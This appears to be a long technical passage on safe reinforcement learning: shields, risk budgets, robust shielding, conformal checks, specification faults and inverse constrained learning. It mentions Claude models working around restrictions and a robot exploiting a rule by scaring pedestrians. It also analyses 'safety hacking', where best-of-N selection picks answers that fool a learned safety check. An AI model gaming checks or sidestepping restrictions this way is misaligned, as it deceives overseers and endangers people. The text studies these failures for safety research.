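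The second guarantee is that the shield never interferes with a policy that is certain to be safe. To prove this, let p be the smallest probability of any possible transition. In a state that the algorithm removed in round k, every action has a possible outcome that was already outside W. Whatever the agent does, it therefore reaches a violation within k steps with probability at least pᵏ. For example, if the brakes fail with probability 0.01, a robot at B has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of being in the pit two steps later. The shield blocks only actions that might lead to a state outside W, and a policy that is certain to be safe never takes those actions.

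Together, the two guarantees separate safety from performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for safety filters, which are similar to shields but also work with continuous states. Suppose the filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Every safe policy then passes through unchanged, and every filtered policy is safe, so the best filtered policy performs exactly as well as the best safe one. The paper also shows that a policy that is ε-optimal in the filtered environment is ε-optimal among safe policies when it runs through the same filter. A poorly trained agent therefore loses reward but does not become unsafe.

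A shield amounts to a table of permitted actions. A reward function can express the same table, but a suboptimal agent may still take forbidden actions. The designer also does not have to write the shield's table by hand, because the algorithm derives it from the specification and the model.

For the delivery robot with its two original routes, the algorithm keeps the depot in W because the long route is safe. It blocks the short route because a collision is possible, whether the probability is 0.05 or one in a million. The designer doesn't need to know this probability, although she would need it to choose a large enough penalty. But the robot earns 8 per delivery instead of 10 even when the danger is tiny. At one in a million, the company gives up 2 million units of reward for each collision it prevents. If the long route also had some risk, however small, the algorithm would remove the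 depot from W, and no shield could guarantee absolute safety.

The guarantees cover only safety properties. With a liveness property such as "eventually delivered", a shield never clearly has to step in. Adding a deadline such as "within 30 minutes" turns the requirement into a safety property that a shield can enforce.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region, so they are computationally equivalent, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows how to convert either kind into the other.

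Pre-shields and post-shields differ in how easily a designer can add them to an agent. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. PPO and deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, both have versions that can do this. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

With a post-shield, the designer must also choose the action that replaces an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes between replacing it with an action from the safe set and projecting it onto the closest safe action. If a steering angle would take a car into a wall, projection would give the nearest angle that avoids the wall. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list as possible replacements a fixed action such as braking, the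 safest available action, and the safe action to which the agent itself assigns the highest value.

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions and the shield pick the highest-ranked safe one. This leaves more of the decision to the agent. It also lets the agent learn about several actions in a single step, because it can update its estimate for each action the shield rejected.

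### Learning behind a shield

When a post-shield overrules the agent, it is unclear what the agent should learn about the action it chose. Suppose the robot chooses the short route, the shield sends it along the long route, and it earns a reward of 8. The robot should credit the 8 to the long route, since that is the route it took. For the short route, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options.

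- The robot records a punishment, say −5. It learns to avoid the short route without ever having a collision, but there is no guarantee that its final policy will avoid every unsafe action.
- The robot records the same 8. Both choices then look equally good, and the robot may go on choosing the short route, which is harmless as long as the shield corrects it.

In both cases the shield must stay on after training. If the designer removed it in the second case and the robot broke the tie with a coin toss, the robot would take the short route half the time and collide on one delivery in 40. A robot trained with a pre-shield has never tried the short route, so its estimate for that route is meaningless.

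*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) considers agents that train with a shield and later have to act without it. Removing the shield can make sense if it is stricter than necessary and entering the states it avoids would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Agents come to rely too heavily on the shield for it to be removed suddenly, so the paper proposes applying it with a probability that gradually falls. The agent then experiences some of the penalties the shield had prevented. During this phase, the absolute safety guarantee no longer holds.

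A learning algorithm that converges on MDPs in general still converges when a shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. For this argument to hold, Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to correct the same choice in the same way every time, or at random with fixed probabilities. They also require the agent to observe the shield's state if the specification depends on past events. At the water tank, for example, the effect of "close" depends on how long the valve has been open, so an agent that observed only the water level would see the same action have different effects at the same level.

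*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short, direct proof that estimates of each action's value converge to the same values wherever they start, even when only some actions are allowed. In each round, the new estimate for an action is its reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the best allowed action in the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their maxima over the same allowed actions also differ by at most d, so the new estimates differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9, any initial difference shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

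This proof works for any fixed table that allows at least one action in every state. Cai and colleagues build their table from a rule that someone has to supply for each state and action, rather than by computing backward. On the hillside, a rule that forbade only moves into the pit would still let learning converge, but it wouldn't keep the robot off the ice.

Convergence doesn't guarantee fast learning, and a shield can speed learning up or slow it down. The agent wastes no time in dangerous states, but the 2025 review warns that exploring such states can sometimes help an agent to generalise. Post-shields can also cause jerky behaviour. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield which waits until the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the agent pushes towards the boundary and the shield pushes back.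 Oh and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to train with the filter on, so that the agent learns what its choices lead to after correction. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents with pre-shields outperformed agents with post-shields. But its pre-shields were active during training and its post-shields only afterwards, so the timing may explain the difference.

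### Experiments and tools

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in several small simulations, including a Pac-Man maze in the 2018 conference version of their paper.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
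| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations; best path found only with a ranking of three actions and no punishment |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| Water tank | No overflow or running dry; three seconds between switches | Under 1 s | Optimal policy found much sooner |
| Pac-Man maze, 18×5 | No collision with the ghost | Under 7 s | Maze cleared from the first episode |

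Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9×9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield, and it never reached the highest reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and did not change learning performance.

The 2025 review adds two demonstrations with delivery drones. In the first, a drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, modelled as trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions.

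In the second demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk within the next 20 steps forced the drone to take the longest of the learned paths, all the way round a building, and its final reward was lower. Shields that tolerated a small risk allowed a shorter path between the buildings. The delivery robot faces the same trade-off on its long route.

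Oh and colleagues tested their filters on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They report that agents with a filter committed no violations during training and, by the end, performed as well as or better than agents without one.

Despite such results, few reinforcement-learning researchers have used shields. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of convenient software. Their program, Tempest, could already compute shields, but users had to read its output and connect it to their learning code themselves. The 2026 toolchain adds a Python library, tempestpy, that works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for learning environments. The designer supplies a model and a safety property, and the library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A wrapper around the environment applies the shield at each step.

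The toolchain also includes MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and opponents, and generates the model for them automatically. In one of these worlds, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the agent with a zero-risk shield quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the opponent caught it throughout training. On a slippery cliff beside lava, the unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

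### What the designer has to supply

A shield needs a model before the agent takes its first step. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable, because judging which actions are safe in a given state requires some idea of what they lead to.

The model can be much simpler than the environment. For absolute safety, it needs only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. It can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In a Pac-Man game used by Goodall and colleagues, the shield's model omits the coins because they don't affect the ghost. Ten coins, each present or absent, would otherwise multiply the number of states by 1,024. According to the 2025 review, the best methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Tempest still lists every state individually, which restricts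 it to small models.

If the model includes a transition that can't happen, the shield remains safe but may block harmless actions. On the hillside, a robot whose brakes never fail could stop safely at B, but a shield computed from the table would keep it away. The second guarantee therefore holds only relative to the model. If the model leaves out a transition that can happen, the first guarantee fails. A shield computed on the assumption that the brakes always hold would allow the robot onto the ice at B and even at C. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by having the agent win automatically as soon as the environment does something the model excludes.

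The designer also has to connect the model to the sensor readings. In tempestpy, she writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, except in MiniGridSafe, where observations and states already match. In the Seaquest experiment, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A real robot has no simulator to read from, so if it misclassifies ice as dry ground from its camera images, the shield will look up the wrong state and may allow an action it would otherwise have blocked.

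## What can a shield guarantee when some risk is unavoidable or the model is unknown?

A shield can rule out collisions only if some policy is certain to avoid them. If every policy has some risk, the designer has to decide how much risk she will accept and over what period.

The period matters because small risks add up. If each trip has a collision risk of r, the chance of at least one collision in n trips is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For 20 trips on the delivery robot's short route, where r is 5%, this chance is about 64%. At 2% per trip, it is about 33%. To keep it at 10% over 20 trips, the designer would have to limit the risk to about 0.5% per trip.

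A designer who cares about a whole 20-trip shift therefore needs a limit on the risk over that shift, but a shield has to accept or reject one action at a time.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* proposes a simple rule for this situation. For each action in each state, a program computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. Call this the action's risk. For a number δ between 0 and 1, a δ-shield allows an action if

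δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action in that state.

With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any action. With δ = 0.2 it may take actions up to five times as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one it can take.

This rule has a weakness: it calculates an action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which the shield does not require. Suppose the long route now has a collision risk of 1% per trip, so a robot that takes it on all 20 trips has an 18% chance of a collision. A shield with δ = 0.2 allows the short route on every trip, because taking it once and then the long route for the remaining trips is never more than five times as risky as taking only the long route. The robot can therefore take the short route on all 20 trips, with a 64%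 chance of a collision.

The paper acknowledges that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. It considers calculating each action's risk assuming the agent will behave as dangerously as possible afterwards. A fixed limit on that risk would give a real guarantee, but it might leave some states with no permitted action.

If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so any δ above 0 blocks every risky action and the δ-shield is the same as an ordinary shield. An additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the safest action's by at most a fixed amount, avoids this problem but still lets risk accumulate.

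In the experiments, the δ-shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited period a violation is often certain and errors in a learned model add up. The table shows the share of Pac-Man games the agent won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a δ-shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
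| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded when there were three or four ghosts, although the average score rose in every maze. The safety model for one maze had about 10¹² states, which the researchers handled by splitting the computation into many models of about a million states each. The largest maze took about six hours.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

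*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* examines whether a better rule could guarantee a limit on risk over the whole run. It defines a shield broadly, as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice the agent actually carries out. The agent's choice may be a probability for each action. The history includes the probabilities the agent used earlier, because taking a risky action with certainty is different from taking it with a probability of one in a hundred.

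The designer sets a limit on the probability of a violation, and a policy is safe if it stays within that limit. She would like the shield to have two properties:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy is safe.
- Strong permissiveness: every policy that is already safe runs unchanged.

An ordinary shield has both properties when the limit is zero. The paper proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

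In its example, the agent first moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a reckless one that always causes a violation. The probability of a violation may be at most 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one state causes a violation half the time, so it is safe, but a policy that is reckless in both always causes one.

Suppose the agent reaches state 1 and chooses the reckless action. Blocking that action would interfere with the safe policy that is reckless only in state 1, so a strongly permissive shield has to allow it. For the same reason, the shield has to allow the reckless action in state 2. But then it also allows the policy that is reckless in both states, which has a violation probability of 1.

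A policy's violation probability depends on everything the policy might do, but the shield has only the history of one run. When the agent is in state 1, that history doesn't show what it would have done in state 2.

### Keeping a record of risk

The paper constructs two shields that make opposite assumptions about the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far. Each choice contributes

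(probability of getting this far) × (risk of the choice − risk of the safest choice).

The shield allows only the safest actions once the next choice would push the total above the limit minus the risk that no policy can avoid.

Suppose a 20-trip shift has a limit of 10% and the long route is again free of risk. The first trip by the short route adds 0.05 to the total risk. The robot starts its second trip without a collision with probability 0.95, so another short trip adds 0.0475 and brings the total to 0.0975. A third short trip would push the total over the limit, so the shield sends the robot along the long route for the rest of the shift. The robot's true collision probability is 9.75%, within the limit as intended.

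This works because the shift can go only one way until a collision happens, provided the robot doesn't choose its routes at random. In the example with two states, however, the reckless action adds 0.5 in either state, and the optimistic shield allows it in both. The shield is strongly permissive, but its safety guarantee is weak because the choices it allows in any single run are consistent with some safe policy, while the agent's overall policy may still be unsafe.

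The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in the other runs. It allows a risky action only after the agent has built up enough credit through safe choices. This makes it strongly safe, but in the two-state example it blocks both reckless actions. In the experiments it was no more permissive than an ordinary shield.

Saturated shields fall between these two. They are strongly safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the reckless action only in state 1 and another allows it only in state 2. Others allow it with probability x in state 1 and 1 − x in state 2. The paper proves that saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, and the designer's choice among them can affect the reward. If the reckless action earns an extra 1 in state 1 and an extra 10 in state 2,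 the shield that allows it only in state 1 gives up most of the possible gain.

No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, but the designer can approach one using a log of past behaviour.

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the highest violation probability of any policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed this choice.
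4. Add the choice if that probability is within the limit. Otherwise leave it out.

Every shield produced along the way is strongly safe. The order of the log matters because a useless risk added early can use up the risk allowance that a valuable one needs later.

The online version starts without a log and updates the shield after every episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it in later episodes. Updating during an episode would be faster but unsafe. In the two-state example, the shield would allow the agent to be reckless in whichever state it reached, so a policy that is reckless in both would always cause a violation.

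The paper tested these shields on four models ranging from 15 to 87,000 states. The table gives results for a delivery drone in a model with 1,859 states. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, and the limit was 0.2.

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Ordinary (safest actions only) | 0 | 21% |
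| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built online | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 24% |

The additive δ-shield often blocked either nothing or everything an ordinary shield would block. In a few cases it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the new shields, but its design doesn't ensure that it will stay within the limit. The new shields need a lot of data. In most cases, they took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness. With an agent that moved the drone at random, they allowed hardly anything beyond the safest actions, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history. Ignoring the history helped in that case.

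All of these shields require complete knowledge of the MDP, including the probabilities that an ordinary shield can do without.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, in which the agent has to declare in advance how it will divide up its risk. They add a number to the state, which works as a budget for the probability of reaching an unsafe state from then on. At the start, the budget equals the designer's limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a mixture of two, and assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

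- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

The second rule ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice. It also means that every run that has reached an unsafe state has a budget of 1. The safety guarantee follows because the average budget can never rise above the limit, so the share of such runs can't either.

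For the 20-trip shift with a limit of 10%, the robot starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes the short route, the collision state must receive a budget of 1, which uses up 0.05 × 1. The robot then has at most (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.053 left if it arrives safely. After a second short trip it has 0.0028 left, so it can take the short route on the third trip with a probability of about 5.5%. It could instead save its budget for later in the shift, when a quick delivery might be worth more.

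The budget also solves the two-state problem. The agent starts with 0.5 and can assign 1 to state 1 and 0 to state 2, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. By declaring its assignment, the agent gives the shield the information that the history lacks. The impossibility proof still holds because it covers shields that receive only the history and the current choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rules earns as much reward as the best policy that keeps within the limit. This result requires exact values for the lowest achievable risks, but close upper bounds give nearly the same reward if some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. The usual method of computing these risks approaches them from below, which could make the shield too lenient. The researchers therefore use a method that also gives upper bounds.

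This problem is a special case of a constrained MDP, with an undiscounted cost of 1 when the agent first reaches an unsafe state. The budget makes the limit hold during training too, which a Lagrangian method does not guarantee.

The researchers tested the method on six tasks with between 81 and about 100,000 states, and set limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in all four single-goal grid worlds. Constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The shielded agent generally learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct path led through lava and it had to find a detour.

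The limit applies to each episode separately, so risk still accumulates over training. In the Pac-Man task, training lasted 500,000 steps and an episode could last at most 1,000, so there were at least 500 episodes. A limit of 1% per episode thus allows five or more captures on average during training. A designer who can't accept five captures has to set a much lower limit or train in simulation.

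A limit on the probability of a collision also does not restrict how often the robot gets into situations where a collision is likely. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the method to requirements that do. Its experiments use the condition that, at every step, the agent still has at least a 60% chance of avoiding unsafe states forever. The agent had to satisfy this condition with a probability of at least 0.5 in one version and 0.9 in another. States below 60% stand for situations in which a person might have to take over.

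Their method extends the state with a probability for each part of the requirement that involves chance and a record of which parts currently hold. They prove that the agent is safe during training and that the best shielded policy is optimal among the safe ones. They tested it on four tasks, the largest of which was again a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states. Like the simpler budget, the method needs the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

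### Learning the probabilities from data

A designer who doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may allow too much risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead use a robust MDP, which gives each state and action a set of possible transition distributions rather than a single one. One can imagine an adversary who picks the worst distribution from the set at every step.

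The requirement is an LTL safety formula that must hold with at least a given probability, whatever the adversary does. The shield again gives the agent a budget, but the average of the next budgets must now stay within the current one for every distribution in the set. The shield provably permits only policies that meet the requirement in the worst case and still lets the agent earn as much reward as the best such policy.

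The second result requires the safety-relevant history to determine any part of the state that the safety model leaves out. Pac-Man meets this condition because the positions Pac-Man has visited determine which coins are left. One of the paper's test tasks does not meet it, because data packets arrive at random without affecting safety, so only the first result covers that task.

The sets come from repeated trials. For each possible transition, the researchers compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. Suppose the collision risk on the short route is the only unknown. After 5 collisions in 100 trial runs, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The shield has to use the upper end, so a risk budget of 10% for the shift doesn't fully cover even one short trip. After 500 collisions in 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to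 between 4.6% and 5.4%. The shield then allows one short trip for certain and a second with a probability of about 88%, close to what it would allow if the designer knew the risk exactly.

When many probabilities are unknown, each interval has to be wider so that all of them are correct together with 95% confidence. That still leaves up to a 5% chance that at least one interval is wrong, in which case the shield may be too lenient in every episode that uses it.

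As with PAC learning for safety properties, the designer must not only run trials but also know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for each possible transition.

The researchers tested both assumptions on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The safety models had up to about 5,000 states. With too few samples, the sets were sometimes so large that no shield could meet the requirement. With somewhat more, the agents were safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the samples increased, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on single estimates often earned good rewards early on, but frequently missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples.

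The safety measurements come from 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a 95% success rate from 90% with any confidence. The case for the robust shields therefore depends mainly on the proof.

The amount of data required is a more serious problem. The bomb world has only 225 states and five actions, but 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would come to 22.5 million. The samples came from a simulator, where a collision does no damage. A real robot would have to take the dangerous actions many times before it had a shield, unless suitable records already existed. If the simulator differs from the real environment, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

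### Checking a whole policy

Counting transitions doesn't work when the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by checking a trained policy instead of blocking its actions.

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
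2. Run the policy in the environment and record how far the predictions are from what happens.
3. Use these errors to put a margin around each prediction, wide enough that a new run should stay within the margins at every step with a probability of at least 90%. With 900 recorded runs, the margins have to cover 811 of them.
4. Take new starting states and check whether any state within the margins is unsafe during the next K steps.

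The third step is conformal prediction, which requires no assumptions about the form of the dynamics or the quality of the network. A poor network produces wide margins, which make the fourth step, reachability analysis, harder to pass.

If a share v of N starting states passes the check, Ma and colleagues give the following lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe for K steps:

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

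Here α is the permitted probability of leaving the margins, and δ (unrelated to δ-shields) allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the bound is only (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if every starting state passes. A designer who needs 99% would need a smaller α and δ, which means wider margins and more data.

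Ma and colleagues also train the policy to be easy to verify, by penalising it when its predicted path, including the margins, comes too close to unsafe states. They tested this in seven settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone. One setting had a 72-dimensional state, far too many dimensions for a method that lists every state. For the pole, their guarantee lasted for at least 50 steps, while none of the five methods they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two of the other methods did about as well with drones, but only because the drones had learned to stay in place and earned almost no reward.

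Because this method evaluates the entire policy, the impossibility proof for shields doesn't apply to it. But the guarantee covers only the policy that Ma and colleagues checked, for K steps from starting states like those in the sample. It doesn't protect the agent during training, and if the policy or the environment changes, the designer has to record new runs and repeat the check.

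## What if the explicit specification is wrong or incomplete?

Every guarantee from a shield, a constraint or a checked policy covers only what someone wrote in the specification. A designer can leave something out of a rule, just as she can forget collisions when writing a reward function. The reward then determines what the agent does wherever the rule allows more than one action.

### Four kinds of fault

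The simplest fault in a specification is a harm that nobody listed. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, and people may also fall into the river and drown unless the robot rescues them. If its only rule is never to push anyone off the bridge, the robot ignores a drowning person and completes its delivery, and a log of rule violations would be empty. A designer could instead list everything the robot may do, so that a forgotten entry makes the robot less useful rather than more dangerous, but if she forgot to list rescues, the robot would be forbidden to carry them out.

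A rule can also be correct while the labels it relies on are wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses the example of a pump that drains a mine. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. If dust blocks the methane detector, the label "methane" stays false, and the shield lets the pump run despite the methane. The log shows no violation either, because it uses the same labels.

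Even with perfect sensors, the environment may break an assumption. The mine's specification assumes that methane and high water never occur together. When they do, one rule requires the pump to run and the other requires it to stay off. No action satisfies both, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Finally, an agent can follow a rule as written and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the delivery robot must never collide with anyone and earns more for faster deliveries. It may learn that pedestrians jump aside if it drives straight at them. The designer identified the right danger, but her rule forbids only physical contact. Singha makes the related point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around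 restrictions, which the company says had minimal real-world impact.

### Over-optimising a safety check

Nobody can define "harmful answer" precisely enough for a simple program to test, so developers often train a model to recognise harmful answers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when a system maximises reward subject to such a learned check. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt. A safety model rejects those that score below a threshold b, and a reward model picks the best of the rest.

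Let g\*(y) be 1 if the answer y is truly safe and 0 if it is not, and let ĝ(y) be the safety model's score, between 0 and 1. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen answer satisfies

ĝ(y) ≥ b and g\*(y) = 0.

In other words, the answer passes the learned check but is unsafe. The same mathematics applies to a robot that draws N whole routes from a fixed policy and picks one. Suppose the delivery robot's safety check is right about every route except one across a frozen canal, which it takes for pavement. One draw in 100 produces this route, and it has the highest reward because it is the shortest. The robot takes it whenever it is among the N candidates, which has probability

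1 − 0.99ᴺ.

This probability is 1% for N = 1, 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. If the route came up half as often, the robot would only need about twice as many draws to reach the same probability. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking can become almost certain for large enough N even when the average errors of the safety and reward models are both arbitrarily small.

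Their general bounds depend on how the reward model scores the answers that pass. Let A(t) be the probability that a single answer passes the check, is safe and has a learned reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Then, for every t,

P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ.

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe answer does, in which case the system must choose an unsafe answer. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe answers gives an upper bound. As N grows, the probability of safety hacking tends to 1 if unsafe answers dominate at the highest scores, and to 0 if safe answers do.

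Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of answers are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the rest fail. The safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe ones. With N = 1, about 2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. With N = 8,192, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the answers that passed did not increase the share of unsafe answers, so selecting by reward caused the increase.

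The effect was much smaller in an experiment with real models. An open-weight model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 was the safety check, and a separate classifier determined which answers counted as unsafe. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% for N = 1 to 13.4% for N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the safety check's decisions were the same. The rates differed because an unsafe answer outscored all the safe ones that had passed in 11.7% of cases with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second.

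A learned constraint can therefore be over-optimised in much the same way as a proxy reward, and a similar remedy helps. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass. If the system's choices stay within a chi-squared divergence χ² of a random choice among these answers, then

P(safety hacking) ≤ κ + √(χ² κ(1 − κ)),

however large N is. With κ = 1% and χ² = 4, this gives at most 21%. To guarantee a rate below 2%, χ² would have to be about 0.01 or less, which leaves the reward almost no influence. The remedy also can't remove the unsafe answers that have already passed. With the second reward model, the regularised method had a rate of 8.7%, which was worse than the 6.8% from simply taking the highest score.

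These results assume that the N answers are independent. An agent that uses the scores from each attempt to guide the next may exploit the check more strongly, but Wachi and colleagues do not analyse that case.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Experts often follow rules that they can't state. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such rules from demonstrations, much as inverse reward design infers a true reward from a stated one. The method takes the task reward as given and looks for constraints that explain why the experts did not collect more of it.

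Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the usual objective. Let r(τ) be the total reward of a run τ, and let φ(τ) be 1 if a proposed set of constraints allows the run and 0 if it does not. The method looks for the φ that maximises the probability of the n demonstrated runs,

Π exp(r(τᵢ)) φ(τᵢ) / Zⁿ,

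where Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) over all possible runs. Forbidding a run that the experts never took makes Z smaller and the demonstrations more probable. Forbidding one that they did take makes the product zero.

Suppose human couriers always take the long route, worth 8, although the short route is worth 10 and the roundabout route 6. Without constraints, the model gives the long route a probability of only 12%. If the short route is forbidden, this rises to 88%. Forbidding the roundabout route as well would raise it to 100%, even if that route is safe, so these methods also look for the smallest set of constraints. Demonstrations are most informative about harmful actions that would have earned a higher reward. The couriers had little reason to take the roundabout route anyway, so the fact that they avoided it is only weak evidence that it is unsafe.

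Different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. If the short route is the only icy one and the only one that passes a school, the couriers may be avoiding the ice, the school or that particular street. All three constraints forbid the same route in this city, but they may forbid different routes in another.

Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid choosing between such explanations. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, is a form of Q-learning that never produces an explicit constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations, and then gives the agent a reward of

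p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × log p.

In a state with p = 0.1, the agent receives a tenth of the task reward and a penalty of about 2.1. The algorithm also lowers the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states towards an upper limit set by the most similar demonstrated state. An earlier method multiplied the safety estimates of all the steps in a run, which is very strict. If every step in a 100-step run is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.37.

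Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The table compares SafeQIL with unconstrained soft actor-critic and with the human demonstrators. Cost measures safety violations.

| Task | Unconstrained: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
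| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

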